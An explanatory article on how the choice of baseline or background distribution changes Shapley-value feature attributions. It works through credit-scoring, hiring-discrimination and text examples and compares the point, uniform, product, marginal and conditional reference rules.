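# How the choice of baseline or background distribution changes Shapley values

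## How a Shapley value is computed for one prediction

A Shapley value measures how much one participant contributed to a result that several participants produced together. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the payoff of a cooperative game among the players. Machine-learning researchers later used it to explain predictions by treating a model's input features, such as income or age, as the players and dividing the prediction among them. To do this, they need a rule for choosing stand-in values for features treated as "absent". Practitioners call the source of these values a baseline or a background distribution, and changing it can change the Shapley values for the same model and the same person.

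Suppose a bank turns down a loan applicant because its model puts the applicant's probability of default at 0.9. Under Regulation B, a US rule on credit decisions, the bank must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to obtain them. The reasons must relate to factors that the bank actually considered or scored, as Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) note in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. The applicant may be using most of the available credit limit, a common warning sign, but how much this added to the score depends on how the model combines it with the rest of the applicant's record. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) define the attribution problem as distributing a model's output for one input among the features of that input. Here the explained input, written x, is the applicant's record,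 and the model's output is f(x) = 0.9.

The best-known tool for computing Shapley values for a prediction is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which gives each feature an importance value for that prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Credit-risk modellers have adopted it widely, according to *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025). *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), a study of high-stakes uses such as fraud detection, credit assessment and healthcare, calls Shapley values the de facto standard for feature attribution.

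### Sharing out a payoff

A cooperative game has a set N of players and a value function v. Any group of players is a coalition, including the empty group and the full set N, and v assigns a number v(S) to each coalition S. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) uses the example of a 100-seat parliament where a bill needs 51 votes. One party holds 35 seats and five small parties hold 13 each. Here v(S) = 1 if the parties in S can pass a bill together, and v(S) = 0 otherwise.

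A party's Shapley value is the average change in v when it enters a room, if the six parties enter one at a time in random order. The large party turns a losing coalition into a winning one only if it arrives third or fourth. That happens in a third of all orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3. The five small parties are interchangeable, so they split the remaining 2/3 equally and get 2/15 each.

For a prediction, the players are the model's d features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present, meaning held at the applicant's values. The random-order form of the Shapley value of feature i is

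$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

where π runs over all d! orders of the features and the set P contains the features that come before i in the order π. Many orders put the same set S in front of i. The features in S can line up in |S|! ways before i, and the remaining features can line up in (d − |S| − 1)! ways after it. Collecting those orders gives the subset form:

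$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

The fraction is just the probability that a random order places exactly the features in S ahead of i.

Suppose the bank's model uses two features, credit utilization (feature 1, the share of the limit in use) and recent missed payments (feature 2). Suppose also that the four values of the game are already given: v(none) = 0.2, v(1) = 0.5, v(2) = 0.4 and v(both) = 0.9. The two features can be added in two orders.

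| Order of arrival | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| 2, then 1 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Utilization gets 0.4 and missed payments get 0.3. These sum to 0.7, the difference between v(both) = 0.9 and v(none) = 0.2. Each feature adds more when it arrives second because the two together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. Averaging over the two orders splits that extra risk between them.

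With two features, every weight in the subset form equals 1/2, but with more features the weights differ. A three-player game from *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) shows this. The empty coalition is worth 0. Players 1, 2 and 3 are worth 1, 2 and 4 alone; the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} are worth 3, 5 and 7; all three together are worth 8. Player 2 adds 2 to the empty coalition (weight 1/3), 2 to player 1 (weight 1/6), 3 to player 3 (weight 1/6) and 3 to the other two together (weight 1/3). The weighted sum is 2.5. The same arithmetic gives player 1 a value of 1 and player 3 a value of 4.5, and the three values add up to 8. Each coalition size gets a total weight of 1/3, which the two single-player coalitions split, while the empty coalition and the pair each get the full 1/3.

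An exact calculation needs v for all 2^d coalitions, which is 4 for two features and 1,048,576 for twenty. Software therefore often uses coalition sampling, which estimates the Shapley value from only some of the coalitions. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) uses a version that draws random orders of the features and averages what each feature adds. The resulting sampling error shrinks as the number of orders grows. This error is separate from the question of how v(S) should be defined.

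### Four axioms about games

Gevaert and Saeys try a simpler way to divide a payoff than averaging over orders of arrival. In their three-player game, this rule gives each player the average worth of the coalitions that include that player. The shares are 4.25, 5 and 6, which total 15.25, although the players earn only 8 together. The rule can also raise a player's share when that player contributes nothing extra. Player 1 adds exactly 1 to every coalition. If player 2 became more productive, and every coalition with player 2 in it rose by 3, player 1's share would rise from 4.25 to 5.75.

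Shapley approached the problem by listing properties that a division ought to have. In their usual modern form there are four:

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to the whole payoff, so Σ φᵢ = v(N) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty coalition.
- Symmetry: two players who contribute equally get equal values. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ = φⱼ.
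- Dummy: a player who contributes nothing gets nothing. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S, then φᵢ = 0.
- Linearity: combining games combines the values. For two games v and w on the same players and any numbers a and b, φᵢ(av + bw) = aφᵢ(v) + bφᵢ(w).

The names vary somewhat. Gevaert and Saeys call a player who adds nothing a null player and use "dummy" for one who adds the same fixed amount to every coalition, like player 1 above. Shapley's own list had only three axioms, according to the *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, because his version of efficiency also covered the dummy axiom. Game theorists also normally set v(∅) to 0. A model's output with every feature absent is rarely 0, but subtracting v(∅) from every coalition's value satisfies this convention without changing the Shapley values, which depend only on differences between coalitions' values.

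Shapley proved in 1953 that exactly one division satisfies all these axioms in every game, and the two formulas compute it. The loan example shows why. Subtracting 0.2 from all four values leaves the sum of three all-or-nothing games. The first is worth 0.3 whenever utilization is present, the second is worth 0.2 whenever missed payments are present, and the third is worth 0.2 only when both are present.

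In the game where only utilization adds value, missed payments are a dummy, so efficiency assigns the full 0.3 to utilization. Likewise, missed payments get the full 0.2 in the game where only they add value. In the game where only the pair adds value, the features are interchangeable, so symmetry gives each 0.1. Linearity then adds these shares, giving 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 for utilization and 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 for missed payments. The axioms determine every step, so no other result is possible. Every game can be broken up this way, which is the core of Gevaert and Saeys's proof. Game theorists call the amounts being divided, here 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, Harsanyi dividends. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) describes the Shapley value as an equal split of each coalition's dividend among its members.

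### Where the values of the game come from

The axioms and the theorem are statements about v alone and involve no model, applicant or dataset. According to Serrano, cooperative game theorists mostly take what each coalition can obtain as given and study only how to divide it. This is reasonable in the parliament, because the seat counts and the majority rule determine which coalitions can pass a bill, whether or not anybody computes a Shapley value.

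A loan model directly gives only one of the four numbers in the example. The bank ran it once, on the complete record, and got 0.9, which is v(both). The other three numbers, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, are supposed to be the model's outputs with one or both features absent. But as Lundberg and Lee observe, most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing input values. This one cannot produce an output without values for both utilization and missed payments.

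Entering a zero for an absent feature does not leave it out, because a zero balance is itself information about a borrower, and often favorable. Some tree-based models accept a code for "missing", but Sudjianto and Burakov point out that the code sends the record down branches the model learned from records with missing data. Those branches do not necessarily represent an average over the values the feature could have taken.

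An older method, which Lundberg and Lee list as Shapley regression values, trains a new model for every subset of features. With twenty features, that means more than a million models. The results describe how predictions change when a model is retrained without a feature. That may be useful, but the applicant wants to know about the particular model that declined them.

So the user, or whoever set the software's default, has to choose a rule for filling in the absent features. With d features, that rule determines 2^d − 1 of the 2^d values. The exception is v(N), which equals f(x) under any rule because no feature is absent. In the loan example, a rule that gave v(none) = 0.4, v(1) = 0.5 and v(2) = 0.8 would have produced Shapley values of 0.1 for utilization and 0.4 for missed payments, which would have changed the bank's leading reason. The total to be shared would also have fallen from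 0.7 to 0.5, because v(none) depends on the rule too.

Explaining a prediction means building a game and then dividing its payoff among the players. To build the game, someone must decide who the players are, which output to explain and what v(S) is for each coalition S. Even choosing the players takes judgment. Sudjianto and Burakov treat a borrower's revolving balance, credit limit and utilization as one player, because utilization is the ratio of the other two and replacing utilization alone would create a record that no applicant could have. They add that the group's Shapley value does not generally equal the sum of its members' separate values. Dividing the payoff is mechanical once someone has chosen the Shapley formula.

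The 1953 theorem covers only how the payoff is divided. Merrick and Taly criticize earlier papers on explanation for relying on the axioms while giving little justification for the games they applied them to. Il Idrissi and colleagues conclude that no way of dividing the payoff can correct a poorly chosen value function, and they consider the choice of value function the most significant decision in feature attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say more cautiously that it is "often" the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based methods.

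The Shapley axioms apply to the value function v, but they are easy to misread as being about the model f. Sundararajan and Najmi trace the confusion to the presence of these two functions. The dummy axiom guarantees zero for a player that never changes v. Under some rules for building v from f, a feature that never changes the model's output, whatever the other features are, can still change v and receive a nonzero value. Similarly, two features may be interchangeable in f but not in v. This ambiguity also affects claims that Shapley values are the uniquely correct way to explain a prediction.

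Efficiency can mislead in a similar way, because a list of contributions that adds up exactly to the score gap looks like a finished audit. Accounting for every point of the gap is useful to the bank. But Sudjianto and Burakov, whose method compares a declined applicant with applicants who passed, warn that an exact sum shows only that the contributions account for the comparison someone specified. They test two ways of selecting the passing applicants and note that neither follows from the Shapley allocation rule.

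## One prediction explained with six references

A moving company screens job applicants with a model that returns 1 for "hire" and 0 for "no hire". The model's two inputs are whether the applicant is male and whether the applicant is a good lifter. Merrick and Taly use this example, which is small enough to work out by hand, to compare several published rules for handling absent features.

They adapted it from Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, a paper partly about detecting discrimination. In that paper's version, sex and lifting ability correlate with each other and with the hiring decisions, so correlations alone cannot show which one the system relies on. The difference matters legally because an employer may be able to defend selection by lifting ability as a business necessity.

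Merrick and Taly define two models. The men-only model hires every man and no woman, whether or not they can lift. The male-lifter model hires only men who are good lifters. The explained input is a man who is a good lifter, x = (1, 1), and both models hire him.

| Applicant (male, good lifter) | Share of applicants | Men-only model | Male-lifter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, not a good lifter (0, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
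| Woman, good lifter (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Man, not a good lifter (1, 0) | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Man, good lifter (1, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Nine in ten applicants are men, half of all applicants are good lifters, and no woman is a good lifter. Since v(both) equals f(x) = 1 under any rule for absent features, the choice of rule can affect only v(none), v(male) and v(lifter).

### One applicant as the reference

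The simplest rule picks one complete applicant r as the reference point and copies the absent values from r:

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\ r_{\bar S})$$

Here S̄ is the set of absent features. The model receives the explained man's values for the features in S and r's values for the rest. Sundararajan and Najmi call the result Baseline Shapley. In 2016, Datta and colleagues had already suggested using person B's features as the replacement values when the question is which features most influenced person A's classification as opposed to B's.

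Let r be (0, 0), a woman who is not a good lifter. With no feature present, both models score r itself and return 0. If only "male" is present, the hybrid is (1, 0), a man who is not a good lifter. The men-only model returns 1 (hire) for him, and the male-lifter model returns 0. If only "good lifter" is present, the hybrid is (0, 1), a woman who lifts well. Both models return 0 for her, although the pool contains no such applicant.

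In the men-only model, being male raises the output by 1 whether it is added first or second, and lifting doesn't change the output, so the attributions are 1 for sex and 0 for lifting. In the male-lifter model, the feature added first doesn't change the output and the one added second raises it by 1, so each gets 0.5.

Now let r be (1, 0), a man who is not a good lifter. He and the explained man have the same sex, so every hybrid has that value for sex too. The men-only model hires both men, so there is no difference to divide and both features get 0. The male-lifter model hires only the explained man, who lifts well, so lifting gets the full difference of 1.

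### Averages over possible applicants

The remaining rules replace the single reference with an average over many possible values. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, give every combination of values the same weight:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|A_{\bar S}|}\sum_{y\in A_{\bar S}} f(x_S,\ y)$$

The set A contains every combination of values that the absent features can take. Their published formula also subtracts the average prediction with no features present, which leaves the Shapley values unchanged. They weighted the combinations equally to avoid assuming beforehand which feature values matter. Later papers call the method IME (Interactions Method for Explanation).

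Štrumbelj and Kononenko use the expression "1 OR 1" as an example. Hiding either input alone leaves the answer at 1, so a method that hides one input at a time gives both inputs zero credit. Hiding both lowers the expected answer to 3/4, because three of the four equally likely pairs contain a 1. The Shapley value divides this drop of 1/4 equally, giving 1/8 to each input.

For the moving company, equal weighting gives each of the four kinds of applicant a weight of 0.25, including women who lift well. With no feature present, the men-only model then averages 0.5 and the male-lifter model averages 0.25. In the actual pool, the averages are 0.9 and 0.5, respectively.

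A product distribution takes its frequencies from the data but treats the features as independent. It draws each absent feature separately from that feature's own column:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S,\ R_{\bar S})\right],\qquad R_j \sim p(X_j)\ \text{independently for each absent } j$$

An applicant drawn this way has a 0.9 chance of being male and, independently, a 0.5 chance of being a good lifter. A woman who lifts well is therefore drawn with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, although the data contain no such women. With no feature present, the male-lifter model's average output is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

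Merrick and Taly attribute this rule to Quantitative Input Influence (QII), the method of Datta and colleagues. So do Sundararajan and Najmi, and *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey that sorts 26 explanation methods by how they remove features. But the original paper doesn't fit that description well. When Datta and colleagues randomize a set of features, they draw the whole set from its joint distribution, and their estimator copies the values together from one row of the dataset. Read that way, QII uses the data distribution, the next rule below. *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2013) matches the product rule more closely, because it considers only reference distributions with independent features.

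The data distribution keeps each reference row whole. The rule draws one complete applicant R from the data D and copies all the absent values from that applicant:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[f(x_S,\ R_{\bar S})\right]$$

This preserves the correlations among the absent features but not their relationships with the present ones. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017 to estimate Shapley values for any model, works this way. According to *Explaining by Removing*, this is the default in the SHAP software.

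With two features, the product and data rules can give different values only for v(none), because correlation between absent features matters only when both are absent. When one is absent, both rules draw it from the same column. For the male-lifter model, v(none) is 0.45 under the product rule and 0.5 under the data rule.

Both rules give v(lifter) = 0.9 for that model. They keep the explained man's lifting ability fixed and take the value for sex from a random applicant. One applicant in ten is a woman, and using a woman's value produces the hybrid (0, 1), which the model rejects. Without that hybrid, sex would get no credit under the data rule.

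In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) call the results of the data rule marginal Shapley values. These values are also called "interventional" because the calculation intervenes on the model's inputs, such as the entry for sex in a person's record, rather than on anything in the world.

### Only the applicants who match

The conditional rule averages the model's output over those applicants who share the explained input's values on the present features:

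$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

If "good lifter" is present, the average includes only good lifters. They are all men in this pool, so both models return 1 for each of them and v(lifter) = 1. If "male" is present, the average includes only men. Five in nine men are good lifters, so the male-lifter model averages 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by this formula. They then simplify the calculation by assuming that the features are independent, which makes the conditional distribution of the absent features the same as their distribution in the whole dataset. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013) had also started from a conditional expectation and then restricted themselves to independent features. Sex and lifting ability are not independent in the hiring pool, so the definition of SHAP and the simplified calculation give different answers. Merrick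 and Taly list them separately, as "SHAP" and "KernelSHAP". The two versions are now called conditional and marginal Shapley values, according to *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for the conditional version.

### Coalition values and attributions

For the men-only model, the six references give these values:

| Reference | v(none) | v(male) | v(lifter) | v(both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
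| Point (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Point (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Product | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Data | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Conditional | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the male-lifter model they are:

| Reference | v(none) | v(male) | v(lifter) | v(both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Point (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
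| Product | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Data | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 0.556 | 1 | 1 |

As in the loan example, each feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. In the male-lifter model under the data rule, "male" contributes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 when added first and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 when added second, for an average of 0.05. "Good lifter" contributes 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 when added first and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 when added second, for an average of 0.45. The two values add up to 0.5, the gap between this man's score and the pool's average.

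Under the conditional rule, the same model gives "male" 0.056 for arriving first and 0 for arriving second. The average is 0.028, and lifting gets the other 0.472. Repeating the calculation for the other rows gives the full set of attributions:

| Reference | Men-only: male | Men-only: lifting | Male-lifter: male | Male-lifter: lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Point (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
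| Uniform | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Product | 0.1 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Data | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Conditional | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |

The bottom four rows are the ones that Merrick and Taly report. The two single-point rows apply the same arithmetic to one reference each.

Every number in the table is exact, apart from rounding in the last row, because the calculation covers all four coalitions and uses the true probabilities instead of a sample of applicants. More computing time or data would not bring the rows closer together. Every row also satisfies the Shapley axioms. Chen and colleagues point out that each version does so for its own value function. Merrick and Taly find it paradoxical that methods all justified by appeal to the same uniqueness theorem give such different attributions for one input.

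The choice of reference also changes the sum of the Shapley values. In the men-only model, this sum is 1 when the reference is the woman who cannot lift, 0.5 under the uniform rule, 0.1 under the product, data and conditional rules, and 0 when the reference is another man.

### What an auditor would conclude

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the company's model is biased by sex and receives only one row of the table for this hired man. Both models discriminate. The men-only model rejects all women, and the male-lifter model would reject a woman who lifts as well as he does. No such woman has applied, so the male-lifter model's bias doesn't show up in the company's past decisions.

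With (0, 0) as the reference, the auditor would catch the problem in both models. Sex gets all the credit in the men-only model and half of it in the male-lifter model. The equal split is reasonable because this man would not have got the job if either feature had been different.

With (1, 0) as the reference, the auditor would clear both models, because sex gets exactly zero in each. In the male-lifter row, lifting gets all the credit, which looks like a legitimate business reason. The arithmetic is correct, but a comparison between two men cannot show how the model treats women. An auditor who wasn't told the reference could not detect this problem.

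The uniform rule leads to the same conclusions as (0, 0), with smaller attributions. Sex gets the entire attribution in the men-only model and half in the male-lifter model. Merrick and Taly consider these attributions intuitively correct, but they warn that in larger problems equal weights can overemphasize unusual inputs that have little to do with the case.

Results under the product and data rules need more careful reading. In the men-only model, sex again gets the entire attribution, but nine in ten applicants are men, so the average score is already 0.9 and being male can raise it by only 0.1. An auditor who looks at proportions would conclude that sex alone drives the score, but one who ignores contributions below, say, 0.2 would miss that the model hires only by sex.

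The male-lifter model is easier to misjudge under these rules. Sex gets about 14% of the total under the product rule and 10% under the data rule, so the auditor would probably call it a minor factor. Yet the model treats its two inputs identically, and the man being explained has the value 1 for both. Merrick and Taly trace the imbalance to the pool, which has more men than good lifters. If more women joined the pool, this man's attribution for sex would rise without any change to the model or to him.

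An auditor reading the conditional row for the men-only model would conclude that sex and lifting mattered equally. Merrick and Taly call this misleading from a fairness perspective, because the model uses sex alone. Lifting gets 0.05 only because it carries information about sex in this pool. An auditor might accept the row as partial evidence of a legitimate lifting requirement, which the model does not have. For the male-lifter model, the conditional rule gives sex 0.028, or about 6% of the total.

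The conditional rule can also make a model seem to use sex when it does not. Suppose the company switched to a model that hires every good lifter, male or female. Datta and colleagues argue that sex should then have zero influence. The data rule gives this result, with attributions of 0 for sex and 0.5 for lifting. The conditional rule gives 0.028 and 0.472, exactly as for the male-lifter model. The two models differ only in how they treat women who lift well, and these women do not affect the conditional attributions because they have probability zero in the data. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that this can lead an analyst to conclude that a model is sensitive to a feature it does not use.

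Whether this is a false alarm depends on what the auditor is looking for. Chen and colleagues note that sharing credit among correlated features may be desirable when the aim is to detect a model's reliance on a protected characteristic through other features. The lifting-only model rejects every woman in the current pool, so an auditor investigating unequal outcomes might want to know that sex predicts its decisions. An auditor checking whether the model uses sex as an input would want a Shapley value of zero.

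For that second auditor, the most informative comparison is with a woman who lifts well, the reference point (0, 1). With this reference, sex gets the full credit of 1 in both the men-only and male-lifter models and 0 in the lifting-only model, which distinguishes the models that use sex from the one that does not. An auditor who picked references only from the company's records would miss this comparison, because the records include no such woman.

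## A single reference point

Baseline Shapley values divide the difference between a model's outputs for two particular inputs among their features. If the explained input is a hired man and the reference point is a woman who lifts as well as he does but was not hired, the attributions divide the gap between "hire" and "no hire" among the features on which the two differ. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo explain why an applicant was declined by choosing a reference applicant whom the model would accept and dividing the gap between the two scores among features such as credit age and past-due accounts. With d features, the calculation needs only the model's outputs for the 2^d records that take each feature's value from one record or the other, so a reviewer can trace every attribution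 to specific inputs.

### Weight times difference

The arithmetic is simplest for a linear model, f(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. Adding feature i to a coalition S changes one entry of the hybrid from the reference value rᵢ to the explained value xᵢ. All the other terms stay the same and cancel:

$$v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S) = w_i\,(x_i - r_i)$$

The right-hand side does not depend on S. Feature i therefore adds the same amount in every order of arrival, and the average over orders is that amount:

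$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - r_i)$$

Suppose a lender computes a score as 0.5 × income (in thousands of dollars) + 4 × years employed, and accepts anyone who scores at least 46. An applicant who earns $40,000 and has been employed for 3 years scores 20 + 12 = 32 and is rejected.

| Reference point (income, years) | Its score | Income | Years employed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (0, 0) | 0 | 20 | 12 | 32 |
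| Mean applicant (40, 8) | 52 | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| Applicant who just passed (60, 4) | 46 | −10 | −4 | −14 |

With the zero reference, the attributions show how the applicant earned 32 points. Both are positive, so they give the lender no reason for the decline. Compared with the mean applicant, this applicant's entire shortfall comes from employment, so a decline letter would name short employment. Compared with the applicant who just passed, both features count against this applicant but income matters more, so the letter would name low income.

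In a linear model, changing the reference point shifts a feature's attribution by the same amount for every applicant. Moving it from zero to the mean lowers income's attribution by 20 and employment's by 32. The difference between two applicants' attributions for the same feature therefore stays the same, but the ranking of features for one applicant may change.

Interactions remove this regularity. If the score also includes a term w₁₂x₁x₂, Nair and colleagues' formula gives

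$$\phi_1 = (x_1 - r_1)\left[w_1 + w_{12}\,\frac{x_2 + r_2}{2}\right]$$

so the reference value of one feature affects the attribution of the other. Suppose the lender adds 0.05 × income × years to the score. With (60, 4) as the reference, income gets −20 × (0.5 + 0.05 × 3.5) = −13.5. With (60, 8), it gets −15.5, although the two reference applicants earn the same.

Nair and colleagues leave the choice of reference open. They report that lenders commonly use values at or near the acceptable maximum, and suggest that percentiles such as the median may be more reasonable. Another option is the closest point that would pass, which shows applicants the smallest change they need to make. But the model's boundary between passing and failing is an estimate, and a lender may struggle to explain to customers why their references differ.

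Which passing point is closest also depends on the units. In the original loan example, with income measured in thousands of dollars, the closest passing point is an income of about $40,400 and 6.4 years of employment, and employment gets 13.8 of the 14 missing points. If the lender records income in tens of thousands instead, the closest point is an income of about $57,100 and 4.4 years. Income then gets 8.5 of the missing points and becomes the leading reason.

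### Features that match the reference

Income has a Shapley value of zero against the mean applicant because both incomes are 40. In any model, linear or not, a feature gets zero when its value is the same in the explained input and the reference. Adding that feature to a coalition replaces a value with itself, so the hybrid input and the model's output stay the same.

A case study by Nair and colleagues shows how much this can leave out. They simulated 50,000 credit-card customers with ten features and trained a neural network to predict default. Their reference point takes the 75th percentile of each feature, and the network gives it a 1.6% probability of default. The cutoff for declining an application is 25%. They then explained two declined applicants, here called A and B:

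| Share of the gap to the reference | A (29.4% risk) | B (85.8% risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Credit age | 59% | 26% |
| Past-due accounts and amounts | 0% | 77% |
| Credit inquiries | 37% | 0% |
| Balances and utilization | 4% | −3% |

The network relies heavily on past-due accounts, but they get a value of zero in A's explanation because neither A nor the reference has any. The zero correctly shows that past-due accounts don't separate A from the reference, but it doesn't show whether the model uses them. A dummy feature would also get zero, so someone who saw only this explanation might conclude that the network ignores past-due accounts. A second calculation, using a reference with several past-due accounts, could distinguish the two cases. A dummy feature would still get zero, while A's clean record would now lower the predicted risk.

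Nair and colleagues measure risk in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On that scale, A's risk is 3.24 above the reference but only 0.22 above the cutoff. Most of the explanation therefore describes how a borderline applicant differs from a very safe one.

### Matching on features that cannot change

Sundararajan and Najmi make deliberate use of this blind spot. They suggest that a declined applicant may find an explanation more useful if it credits only features the applicant can change, such as having a high school diploma, and not age. To produce one, the lender chooses a reference that matches the applicant on the unchangeable features, which then receive exactly zero attribution.

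Extending the loan example shows what happens to the hidden effect. Suppose the score also adds 0.5 points per year of age, and the pass mark is 60. The applicant is 24 and now scores 44, which is 16 points short. Both of the following reference applicants score exactly 60:

| Reference applicant | Income | Years employed | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 44, employed 4 years, aged 44 | −2 | −4 | −10 |
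| Income 64, employed 4 years, aged 24 | −12 | −4 | 0 |

The first row attributes 10 points to age, and the second row attributes those points to income instead. A 24-year-old with four years of employment needs an income of 64 to pass, while a 44-year-old needs only 44. The matched explanation attributes the extra 20 to the applicant's income.

The second row is the useful one for someone planning to apply again next year, because it gives the income that a person of this age would need. An auditor looking for age discrimination who relied on that row would miss the factor that was largest in the first comparison. A lender could choose the matched reference to hide that factor, so the explanation should name the features on which the two people match. Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge that this flexibility has a drawback, since somebody has to select the reference and work out how the explanation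 depends on it.

### Zeros, averages and blanks

Many users never make this choice because their software has a default. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for explanation methods, uses zero unless otherwise specified, on the grounds that zero is "typically considered a neutral choice". On a credit record, however, an all-zero reference describes an applicant with no income, which is a bad sign, and no missed payments, which is a good one. If the model stores housing status as separate yes/no columns, such as renting and owning, that applicant also has no housing status.

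The meaning of zero can also change with the scale. One of Sundararajan and Najmi's axioms requires a temperature to get the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. Baseline Shapley values satisfy it if the user converts the reference along with the input, but entering 0 on both scales picks two different temperatures. Many modellers also standardize features by subtracting the mean, so zero then stands for the average. In the original loan example, this step alone would change the attributions from (20, 12) to (0, −20).

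Averages work poorly for categories. The mean applicant in the moving company's pool has a value of 0.9 for "male" and 0.5 for "good lifter". No real applicant has these values, and neither hiring rule covers them. The median for "male" is 1, which real applicants do have, but using it as the reference gives every man a Shapley value of zero for sex, just as the reference (1, 0) did. Medians cause the same problem for counts that are usually zero. In Nair and colleagues' data, even the 75th percentile is zero for all five past-due and inquiry features.

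If the baseline for a photograph is a black image, pixels that are already black get a Shapley value of zero, even if the model recognizes a black cat by those pixels. The hybrid images, which mix black pixels with pixels from the original, are also unlike ordinary photographs, as Sundararajan and Najmi point out.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attributions. Some researchers look for neutrality in the model's output instead of the input values. Sundararajan and Najmi's uniqueness theorem for baseline Shapley values assumes the reference is already given, so it does not help in choosing one.

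### Choosing a reference for text

For short sentences, *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) uses a bland counterpart as the reference. In one example, FinBERT, a language model that rates financial sentiment from −1 to 1, scores a sentence about a company's strong earnings for the quarter at 0.94. The reference sentence mentions only a financial statement for the year and scores −0.04. Of the 0.98 difference, "strong" gets 0.95, "earnings" gets 0.05 and "for this quarter" gets −0.02. The opening words, "the company reported", appear in both sentences and get zero.

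Chen and Guo also asked ChatGPT-5.2 to score the risk sections of companies' annual reports from 0 to 10, treating the text under each heading as one feature. They considered an empty text and an earlier year's text as references. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, scored the maximum of 10 for its 2022 report. Relative to the empty text, credit risks contributed 4.04 to that score and market and liquidity risks contributed 2.75.

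Chen and Guo compared the 2021 text for the shoe company Crocs with that of 2020. Financial and accounting risks got a value of 2.80, which they link to debt from an acquisition. Risks related to the economy got −0.70 because the pandemic had eased. The negative value means that this section had become less alarming, not that it described something reassuring. Chen and Guo expect no section on material risks to get a negative value when the baseline is an empty text. With the previous year's text as the baseline, even a grave danger would get zero if the company repeated it word for word.

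They consider both references valid, one for absolute risk and the other for changes in risk. But they used the two references on different companies and with different prompts, so their figures do not isolate the effect of the reference.

### Two references on the same inputs

*OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) compares two baselines for neural networks that predict the solutions of physical equations. It treats each cell of the input map as a feature and sets absent cells either to zero or to the average of that map. One test involves Darcy flow, in which fluid seeps through a material that is more permeable in some places than in others. Another involves a substance that spreads through a material while partly sticking to it.

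On maps with 1,024 cells, the attributions under the two references had a median correlation of −0.24 for Darcy flow and −0.02 for the spreading substance. The researchers also ran Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the reference to the input. When both methods used the same reference, their attributions had a median correlation above 0.95 in all four cases, so estimation error is unlikely to explain the disagreement between references.

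A better explanation is that zero means no heat in a heat model, whereas zero permeability blocks flow through a cell. In the plotted Darcy example, the zero reference therefore concentrates credit in the cells that control flow into the point of interest. With the average as the reference, fluid can pass through every cell, so cells across the whole map receive credit.

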